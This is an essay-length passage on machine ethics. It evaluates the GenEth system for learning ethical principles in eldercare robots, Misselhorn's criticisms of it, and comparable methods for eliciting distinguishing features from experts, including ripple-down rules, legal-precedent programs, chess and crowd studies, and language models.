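Anderson and Anderson defend the list on the grounds that GenEth can change it to fit the cases and that ethical principles do not seem to need higher-order relationships between features. The ethicist can indeed always add "fairness" or "unwaived promise" to the list, and the arithmetic will work, but a longer list doesn't help GenEth learn what makes a division fair or who can waive a promise. There is little evidence for the second point, because none of the published medication or driving cases requires the system to divide anything between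 people or work out who has a claim on whom. Those domains may well not need relations, but a robot that looked after a whole corridor of residents would need them.

### Time and probability

The Andersons think that time and probability, which they call "meta-features", may belong not in the principle but in the part of a machine that works out the current degrees, as in the medication robot.

The Andersons could use the same idea to answer Dancy, though they do not. Duress could be a meta-feature that reduces the degree of promise-keeping to 0, and a receptive audience could be one that raises the degree of humour. The principle would then contain only features with a fixed direction, and context would affect only the scoring.

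That division works well when the scoring is a factual matter, such as how soon a patient will be in pain without a dose, but less well when it involves a moral choice. Suppose missing one medicine is certain to cause a mild headache, while missing another carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm a thousand times as bad. A program that multiplies severity by probability gives both the same degree. An ethicist might want to respect a refusal in the first case but notify the overseer in the second, because she thinks a small chance of disaster deserves extra caution. If the cases were otherwise alike, GenEth would report a contradiction, and she would have to treat risk as a feature or change how the program scores it.

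So the ethicist can use the dialogue to test the boundary between features and meta-features, provided she uses the machine's scoring when she enters cases. If she estimates the degrees herself, she will probably allow for the extra caution without noticing, and the machine will later apply the principle to numbers that don't include it.

Anderson and Anderson suggest that the principle could include probability by giving a clause a degree of certainty, based on how large a majority of ethicists supported the cases behind it. This would treat disagreement among ethicists as uncertainty about a single right answer, but there may be more than one reasonable answer in the care of elderly people.

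### Misselhorn's objection from care

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn calls the Andersons' work the most detailed and promising attempt to give a care system moral capacities, but argues that it cannot meet the needs of care. She makes three criticisms in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (2019). First, the Andersons rely on ethical experts, even though reasonable people disagree about how to live and those affected should have a say. Second, their duties concerning harm, benefit and autonomy are too coarse, because they merge physical health with mental well-being and omit dignity, bodily integrity and privacy. Third, the learned rules apply rigidly to everyone, regardless of what each person values.

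In *Machine Ethics in Care*, Misselhorn (2024) extends the criticism to the dialogue used to discover duties. She doubts that dignity, privacy and intimacy simply fall under the existing principles, or that they can be quantified and weighed against each other. She also considers it paternalistic for experts alone to decide which features of a care situation matter. The Andersons have since tried to give some weight to crowd-sourced opinion, but Misselhorn thinks this would only add the majority's view to that of the experts.

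The complaint about coarse duties is the easiest to answer, because GenEth can add privacy as soon as an ethicist enters a case that needs it. The eldercare robot already had seven duties. GenEth does not sum the scores for different duties, so scoring privacy would not force it to trade privacy for health. But it would still have to score every breach of privacy on one scale, and it is hard to say whether being watched in the bath is one or two steps worse than having one's medical records sent to a hospital.

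Misselhorn's point about individuals is more serious. In one of her examples, a resident has stopped moving. Someone who fears a fall would welcome a robot that checked on her at once, but someone who values his independence would find it annoying. If the ethicist enters both cases with the same degrees and gives each resident what he or she wants, the verdicts conflict. The cases differ in the residents' values, but each resident's values are the same whether or not the robot intervenes, so they disappear in the subtraction, as duress does.

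Misselhorn slightly overstates the case in saying that the Andersons' method prevents their system from adapting to individual values. An ethicist could score an intervention as a serious violation of autonomy for the independent resident and a slight one for the other, and the residents' preferences would then affect the outcome. But this scoring would not let residents rank the duties differently, because the ranking is in GenEth's clauses, which are the same for everyone in the domain.

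Her alternative combines a fixed framework of values with learning from each user. She takes the framework from the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which sets out what people need to be able to do and be in order to flourish, such as having bodily health and forming their own idea of a good life. The 2019 article describes four steps:

1. Researchers interview people in care about which values matter to them. They discuss the answers in focus groups with ethicists, partly because some old people may have come to believe that they deserve little.
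2. They write scenarios in which those values conflict, such as constant medical monitoring, which sets health against privacy.
3. They turn the scenarios into algorithms that can recognise a user's priorities.
4. Each user chooses between options in the scenarios, and the system adapts to those choices and to later corrections.

Misselhorn calls the result a "moral avatar", an extension of the user's own moral character that the user can overrule at any time. She intends it for people who are physically frail but able to make fundamental decisions about their lives. In 2019 she presented it as a roadmap that nobody had yet carried out.

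Interviewing the people affected is a better way to find features such as privacy than waiting for an ethicist to enter two cases that happen to conflict. A resident who dislikes being watched can say so. But once the system is in use, it learns only how a user ranks the values identified in the interviews. If a user's choices conflicted because of something nobody had mentioned, the system would revise her ranking, whereas GenEth would prompt for the missing feature. The two methods could be combined, with the user in the ethicist's place and GenEth checking her choices for contradictions.

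The avatar also suits a home with one resident better than an institution with many. Misselhorn limits her argument to situations that mainly affect the person in care, where other people's claims are secondary. If two avatars faithfully represented Anna and Ben, each might assign both of the robot's hours to the person it represented, and neither would contain a rule for dividing the hours between them.

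## Has asking experts for a distinguishing feature worked in other systems?

GenEth's published dialogues are too few and too short to show whether its question works in general. Researchers in other fields have been asking experts a similar question since the 1980s, which is why one case should get a different answer from another. They have asked it about blood tests, lawsuits, chess positions and paintings, sometimes with hundreds of examples to check the answers against.

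| Method | What prompts the question | Can the answer be a new feature? | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple-down rules | An expert rejects the program's conclusion | Not usually; the expert picks from recorded differences | Rules added in use; errors on test cases |
| Legal distinguishing | The other side cites a precedent | No; designers fix the list of factors | Mainly law students' skill at arguing |
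| Argument-based machine learning | The program predicts a labelled example badly | Yes | Accuracy on 100 chess positions |
| Flock | Workers compare examples from different classes | Yes | Accuracy on six prediction tasks |

### Ripple-down rules

Ripple-down rules are a way to correct an expert system (a program that applies an expert's rules) while it is in use. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) traces them to Garvan ES1, a 1980s medical program that added comments to patients' biochemistry reports. Its maintainers concluded that experts always justify their conclusions rather than explain how they reached them, and that the justification changes with the context.

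To make use of this habit, the program stores each rule with the case that led to it. When an expert rejects a conclusion, the program retrieves the case behind the faulty rule and lists the recorded differences between that case and the new one. The expert picks one or more of these differences, and the program adds an exception that applies only when they are present. The old rule stays in place, so the old case still gets the same answer.

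Richards illustrates this with animals. Suppose the program has learned from a frog that croaking animals are frogs, and is then given a toad, which also croaks. The expert rejects the program's answer, "frog". The toad's record includes short back legs and black spots, and the frog's includes neither, so the expert can choose either feature to distinguish them. Either choice corrects the mistake, but if the expert chose the spots, the program would later misclassify a spotted frog.

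In a version of the method that allows several conclusions at once, the toad is also misclassified as a leopard, because an earlier rule, based on a leopard, classifies any animal with black spots as one. The expert can add an exception for short back legs, but the rule then defines a leopard as an animal with black spots whose back legs are not short. No zoologist would offer this definition, although it fits every recorded case. Richards points out that the exception would have been unnecessary if the expert had originally mentioned the leopard's growl as well as its spots.

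Kang, Preston and Compton note in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that when a new rule must exclude several stored cases, there may be no difference that separates the new case from all of them, or only trivial ones. For example, if the new case has features *a* and *b*, and one stored case has only *a* and the other only *b*, neither feature separates the new case from both. The program therefore has the expert compare the new case with one stored case at a time. The expert picks *b* to distinguish it from the first and *a* to distinguish it from the second, and the new rule requires both features.

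This does not help if a stored case matches the new one on every recorded feature, because the list of differences is then empty and the expert has nothing to pick. GenEth was in this position with the silent patient. With ripple-down rules, the knowledge engineer who builds the system normally chooses the features at the start, and the expert does not usually add to them.

Within that limit, the method has worked at a far larger scale than in GenEth. PEIRS, a system for interpreting pathology reports, went into routine use with about 200 rules. Kang and colleagues report that it grew to about 1,800, all of them added by an expert without a programmer's help. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2011) analysed several years of activity logs from a company that sells such systems. Experts kept adding knowledge for years, and they could do so very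 quickly however large or old the system was. These results concern how easily experts can answer and don't establish how good the answers are.

In the 1990s, Kang and colleagues tested the quality of the answers by replacing the human expert with a program. This simulated expert had already learned from the whole data set and used its own rules to choose among the differences. The data came from chess, noughts and crosses, and Garvan ES1's medical cases. In each domain, the researchers ran nine random orderings of the cases and kept the last quarter for testing. Simulated experts with some expertise produced error rates comparable to those of an established learning algorithm, but the one that picked differences at random did not.

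The comparison with the learning algorithm favors the system that consulted the simulated expert, because that expert had learned from the test cases too. We learn more from the failure of random choice. A randomly chosen difference separates the two cases just as well as a relevant one, and the errors it causes appear only on later cases. So a project that judges a new feature by whether it removes the contradiction will miss these errors.

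Researchers still use and extend the method. *Paul Compton's home page* lists a 2023 paper that applied it to credit-risk cases that a machine-learning system had misclassified for lack of examples. Compton's current aims also include building systems that recognise when a case is outside their competence, which would suit GenEth. An older paper, *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, also aimed for a program that would request help itself instead of waiting for an expert to notice an error. But a program can judge a case unusual only from what its record contains. If nobody had recorded that a police officer was waving the driver out of the lane, the officer's presence could not prompt the program to ask for help.

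### Distinguishing precedents

When an opponent cites an earlier decision, a lawyer can "distinguish" it by pointing to a relevant difference between that case and the present one. In the 1980s, Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built a program called HYPO that did this for American trade secret disputes. It described each case by up to 13 dimensions, such as how many outsiders had learned the secret, and each dimension favoured one side as it increased.

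Suppose a company that had taken security measures won its case even though it had revealed its secret during negotiations. If a second company in the same position cites that decision but had also published its secret, the defendant can distinguish the precedent on that ground. HYPO could find such differences. It could also create hypothetical cases by moving a real case along a dimension, and some of these could serve as test cases. GenEth instead prompts its user for cases that would test its principle.

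CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed in the 1990s to teach law students, used 26 factors that are either present or absent in a case. It grouped them under more general headings, so a student could also challenge a distinction between two cases. If the company in the earlier case had made its employees sign confidentiality agreements and the company in the present case had not, the student might reply that the present company protected its secret in another way. An ethicist could challenge a proposed feature in the same way, by arguing that two patients had both made their wishes clear even though they were described differently.

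Aleven and Ashley compared students who used the program with students whom an experienced instructor taught in small groups. Both groups improved about equally in their basic skill at arguing from cases, but the instructor's students did better at writing a full legal memorandum. This is good evidence that comparing cases can be taught, but it provides no evidence about discovering factors, because the program's designers had supplied all 26.

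GenEth does not record the reason for a verdict. In a model of legal precedent that the philosopher John Horty published in 2011, a judge gives a reason as well as a verdict, and the decision establishes that this reason outweighs all the factors on the losing side of that case. Later courts must respect this ranking, but they may decide differently if a new case has a further factor favouring the side that lost.

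A recorded reason would make a difference in the medication case of the silent patient, where both the small benefit and the patient's failure to respond supported notifying the overseer. If the ethicist's reason was the silence alone, the system should also notify the overseer about a silent patient who has nothing to gain from the medicine, unless there is some further reason against it. If her reason was the silence together with the benefit, the verdict doesn't settle that patient's case.

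GenEth's difference tuple is the same for either reason, and its learned clause treats silence as sufficient. Recording the ethicist's reason would require one more answer from her per case, and GenEth would no longer have to infer which parts of the tuple had mattered. Her stated reason might still differ from her actual one, but Horty's model binds later courts to the reason the judge gave, whatever the judge was really thinking.

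### Explaining chess positions

Argument-based machine learning also records reasons, and the expert can answer with a feature that the program does not yet have. The position paper *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning* justifies this approach on the grounds that experts cannot provide all the relevant knowledge in advance and need to see some results first.

In 2008, Možina, Guid and colleagues tried the method on the "bad bishop" in chess, in *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*. A bishop moves only on squares of one colour, so its own pawns can hem it in by standing on that colour. Players agree on the general idea but find it hard to define. Coauthors Jana Krivec, a woman grandmaster, and Matej Guid, a FIDE master, served as the experts. They judged the black bishop in 200 positions from real games and called 78 of the bishops bad. The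 program learned from 100 of the positions, and the researchers tested it on the other 100.

Each round had the following steps:

1. The program learned rules from the recorded features and repeatedly tested itself by holding back some of the learning positions. It selected the position that it had predicted worst.
2. It asked the experts why the bishop in that position was bad, or not bad. They could say that they did not know, in which case it chose another position.
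3. If their explanation used a concept that was not on record, the researchers programmed it as a new feature.
4. The program learned again, now with the requirement that at least one rule for that position must use the experts' reason.
5. It looked for a position with the opposite label on which the new reason had made its predictions worse. If it found one, it asked why the two positions differed, and the experts improved their explanation.

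The program started with about 100 features from CRAFTY, an open-source chess program. The first question was about a bishop that the experts had judged not bad. They said that pawns did not seriously restrict its mobility. CRAFTY's measure of mobility counted every piece in the bishop's way, so the researchers wrote a new one that counted only pawns.

The program then found a bishop that scored well on the new measure but was bad. Comparing the two positions, the experts said the bad bishop had more of its own side's pawns on its colour, some of them in the centre. The researchers added a feature that scored such pawns by where they stood. The program learned that a bishop is not bad if it can reach at least 4 squares by the pawn-only measure and its pawn score is at most 32. This rule covered 39 of the learning positions, and the experts had judged all 39 bishops not bad.

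After eight rounds, the experts had supplied seven explanations and the researchers had added five features. Accuracy on the test positions rose from 72% to 95%. Answering "not bad" every time would have scored about 61%. The experts said that the final rules were closer to their own understanding than the first ones, and that in practice they could not have defined the concept without the program's questions.

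Both the features and the reasons contributed to this gain. Možina and colleagues gave the new features to three ordinary learning algorithms, and all three improved. One of them was the same rule learner without the experts' reasons, and the version with reasons did better than all three. This result supports recording why an example has its label, as does Horty's model.

The program could not use one of the experts' answers. It had asked why one blocked bishop was bad and another was not, and the experts explained that the second bishop, together with the queen, could create serious threats against the opposing king. Možina and colleagues accepted this as completely relevant but found it practically impossible to program, because it would have required several very sophisticated features, so the program moved on to a different comparison. An expert can therefore state the difference clearly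 and still give the program nothing it can record. This concept reached its 95% without that answer, but another concept might need such an answer.

The chess study also has a safeguard that GenEth lacks. Once the researchers had programmed a feature, the same code scored it in all 200 positions, including the 100 not used for learning, so nobody could change the score of a single position to remove a conflict. A simple sensor that detected whether a patient responded could have protected GenEth's interaction feature in the same way, but respect for autonomy would be much harder to compute.

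The program also asked a question when it predicted an example badly, even without an exact contradiction. A similar program could therefore detect problems that GenEth's checks miss, such as the dominance clashes between driving cases. It would need enough examples to hold some back, and GenEth's four medication cases are too few.

### Asking a crowd

Flock, a system Justin Cheng and Michael Bernstein presented in 2015, asked many online workers, instead of one or two experts, to compare examples. It showed them pairs from different classes, such as paintings by two impressionist artists, and collected their reasons for telling the two apart. It grouped similar reasons into features and had workers score further examples on them. A learning algorithm then weighted the features. Flock could also direct workers to the examples on which the existing features predicted poorly.

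Cheng and Bernstein tested Flock on six tasks, ranging from detecting deception to identifying a painting's artist. Models built on the crowd's features were over 10% more accurate than the crowd's direct guesses, and they had a similar advantage over models built on standard machine-extracted features. Combining both kinds of feature could improve accuracy further.

The important result for GenEth is that Flock did better than direct guesses. The same sort of people who named useful features were worse than Flock at combining them into a judgment. Flock also did not rely on any worker's explanation being right, because a feature that did not help to separate the examples received little weight. An ethics project could likewise collect proposed features from nurses, patients and ethicists and use verdicts to test which ones are predictive. It would need many verdicts, because many irrelevant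 features would fit a set of only four perfectly.

### Letting the program invent the concept

Inductive logic programming, the kind of learning that GenEth uses, can create new features without an expert supplying them. In a technique called predicate invention, the program creates a concept that is in neither the examples nor the background knowledge, because the concept shortens its rules or allows a rule it couldn't otherwise form.

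The standard example is learning what a grandparent is from records of mothers and fathers. Without a new concept, the program needs four rules: a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. If it invents a relation that holds when one person is the mother or the father of another, it needs only three rules, two to define the relation and one to apply it twice. The program invents this relation without its usual name, "parent". CIGOL, an early program that Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine described in 1988, prompted its user to approve and name the concepts it invented.

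People can sometimes use concepts that such programs learn, even if they could not have found them themselves. Dyoub and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which participants failed to learn a relational concept from the data but applied the program's definition of it correctly.

Predicate invention could not have produced GenEth's interaction feature, because it builds new concepts, such as the parent relation, from facts already on record. The silent patient and the patient who refused had identical records of harm, benefit and autonomy, so any concept defined from those records must apply to both patients or to neither. The program could separate them only by inventing a label that meant "Case 4 and not Case 2", which would not help it classify a new patient.

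Invention could help when a program has the facts on record and lacks only the concept. A care robot that stored how many hours each resident needed and received might construct the concept of time in proportion to need. It might also construct a concept that fitted the cases by accident, so a person would still have to decide whether the concept was a moral reason. With GenEth, a person must both find the missing fact and judge whether it matters, but a program with richer records could help with the search.

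### Learning ethical rules for customer service

In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019), Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini and Francesca Lisi use inductive logic programming on ethical cases without GenEth's dialogue. Their program learns which of a customer-service chatbot's answers are unethical. A trainer enters requests and answers, with a verdict on each answer, and the program turns the text into logical facts.

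In the first example, the chatbot sells a product as a healthy way to lose weight without evidence, and the trainer calls this unethical. The program starts with a rule that every answer is unethical. The trainer then accepts an answer that has supporting evidence, so the program limits the rule to answers without evidence. Later, the trainer condemns an answer that exploits the customer's emotions and spreads a false belief, but accepts one that exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, so the program adds a rule against spreading false beliefs.

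The program found a distinguishing feature without asking anyone because the feature was already in the record. The designers decide beforehand, in mode declarations, which concepts a rule may contain. In this example they allowed only missing evidence, false belief and exploited emotions. Suppose the trainer accepts one answer and condemns another that is identical on all three but reveals a different customer's address. No rule made from those concepts can classify both answers correctly. The 2019 paper describes no question that would lead the trainer to mention privacy.

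*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that does ask a person for help. The system monitors a chatbot and warns of unethical answers. If its rules give no verdict on an answer, a human supervisor labels it as ethical or unethical and enters the information that the learning program needs. This lets the supervisor fill gaps in the system's knowledge, but only when the rules give no verdict. If an answer reveals an address, an existing rule might wrongly clear it or already apply to it for some other reason, and the system would not ask the supervisor about it. The designers also still have to write the mode declarations by hand.

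The system's handling of missing facts can hide a poor description. One learned rule classifies an answer as unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan that is not relevant to the customer's question. When the chatbot calls a product environmentally friendly, the system has no information about relevance, so it treats the slogan as irrelevant and judges the answer unethical. If someone adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the system withdraws the verdict. This default is sensible for a monitor that only issues warnings, but it means that the system can reach a confident verdict because information is missing, which is when GenEth's user most needs a prompt.

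Neither paper reports an accuracy figure. Dyoub and colleagues explain that the field has no objective, measurable criteria for how well a machine behaves morally. By 2021, they had tested their prototype on a very small set of examples and set up a website to collect more.

### What carries over to ethics

Flock's painting task has an answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion, because one of the two artists painted the picture. Ethics has no such independent test, so Flock's figures cannot show that features named by comparing examples lead to correct moral verdicts.

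The chess result resembles a result in ethics because Krivec and Guid supplied both the labels and the explanations, and no engine or tournament result confirmed that the bishops they called bad were bad. The 95% therefore measures how well the program predicted their judgments in positions it had not learned from. A project could measure the same thing for an ethicist by having her judge 200 medication cases before the dialogue began. It would train the program on half of them and test it on the other half to see whether adding interaction improved its predictions.

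Such a test would expose a feature such as "notifying on a Tuesday", which resolves one contradiction but doesn't help predict other verdicts. It would also show whether the feature the ethicist named distinguishes the cases in the way she says, at least across the range she judged. It could not detect a prejudice that affected all 200 verdicts, and if her verdicts changed with the order of the cases, that inconsistency would limit the accuracy any feature could achieve.

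The findings about method apply to ethics better than the accuracy figures do. Experts who cannot define a concept can often say why two particular cases differ. Adding the feature they name improves learning, and recording which case the reason explains improves it further. If the difference they name is arbitrary, it corrects the current case but makes the system worse on later ones. These findings don't depend on the expert being right, so they should hold for ethicists as far as they hold for chess players and pathologists.

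### Language models as proposers of features

Ripple-down rules can list only the differences that somebody has recorded, and GenEth cannot list any. A language model can process the verbal descriptions that neither method uses. Given the patient who refused and the patient who stayed silent, it could suggest that the second might be asleep, deaf, confused or unwell, and the ethicist could choose from that list. This would combine the easy task that pathologists performed thousands of times with the open vocabulary of the chess study.

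*Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether models notice what experts notice. The researchers collected 196 dilemmas with expert opinions, mostly about research and engineering, and used 51 of them to test GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model wrote a five-part analysis, with one part listing the key factors, and the researchers scored how closely each part resembled the expert's.

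GPT-4o-mini scored 0.484 on key factors, DeepSeek-V3 0.477, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.437 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.436. All four scored lower on proposing a resolution, between 0.25 and 0.30. Four non-experts also answered. Their key factors matched the experts' wording much less closely than the models' did, though the gap was smaller when answers were compared by meaning.

Du and colleagues describe the models' overall performance as roughly 40% to 60% accuracy, but these numbers combine four measures of textual similarity and are not the share of factors that a model found. The most heavily weighted measure (0.54) compares the general meaning of two passages, and the others compare words, phrases and spelling. A model could therefore score well by discussing the right subject even if it missed the decisive factor, and could score badly despite naming every factor if its wording was unfamiliar.

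Another problem with the comparison is that language models divided the experts' essays into the five parts under an instruction to keep each part very short. In one dilemma, a senior colleague claims the discovery of a compound that a graduate student synthesised. The expert says that a review committee should ask whether the experiments had been planned in advance, whose idea they were, how novel the idea was and how hard it was to carry out. Facts like these would separate this case from one with the opposite verdict. In the sample summary that Du and colleagues gave the models to imitate, the key factors are only originality, effort and the distinction between intellectual and technical contributions, in a collaborative setting. The summary omits whether anyone had planned the experiments, so a model would gain nothing by mentioning it when compared with a reference text condensed in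 this way.

The four models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are out of date. The measure would be weak for any model. Du and colleagues also asked for an analysis of one dilemma at a time, while GenEth needs the difference between two.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026) comes nearer to having a model supply the duties. A language model, Gemma-4 31B, extracted dilemmas from four classic works of literature. For each dilemma, it wrote a description of the situation and two competing duties in a form that a logic program could check. The program tested whether a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. A model can therefore express a moral conflict precisely enough for a machine to use. The check shows that the two duties conflict as written, but not that they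 are the most important considerations in the story.

The researchers then used these dilemmas to train a smaller model to argue well. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, compared them in pairs and learned to produce answers like the ones it picked. After training, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous moral choices, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at matching fables to their morals, with five options for each, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also accepted a user's misleading framing of a question in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%.

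GenEth also works by removing inconsistency, and this experiment clearly shows that consistency can improve without judgment improving. The trained model was small, though, and the experiment doesn't show that the same thing happens in GenEth's dialogue, where a person answers the questions. The result is most directly a warning against judging a model's proposed features by how well the model argues for them, because the training rewarded better arguments.

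Another result bears on how to ask the question. When the smaller model was given each party's account of a conflict in turn, it sided with whoever was speaking in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after. If a model with that tendency is told that an ethicist wants to report the silent patient and respect the refusal, it will probably produce a reason. It might produce an equally good one if told the reverse, for instance that a silent patient is resting and that a refusal deserves a second opinion.

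A project could guard against this by showing the model the two descriptions without the verdicts and asking for every difference that might matter. The ethicist would pick a feature from the list, and other people would score it blind. To test the lists, the project could use pairs of cases for which ethicists had already named the difference, and count how often the model's list included it. The pairs would have to be new, because a current model may well have been trained on the Andersons' papers and could then produce the feature "interaction" from memory.
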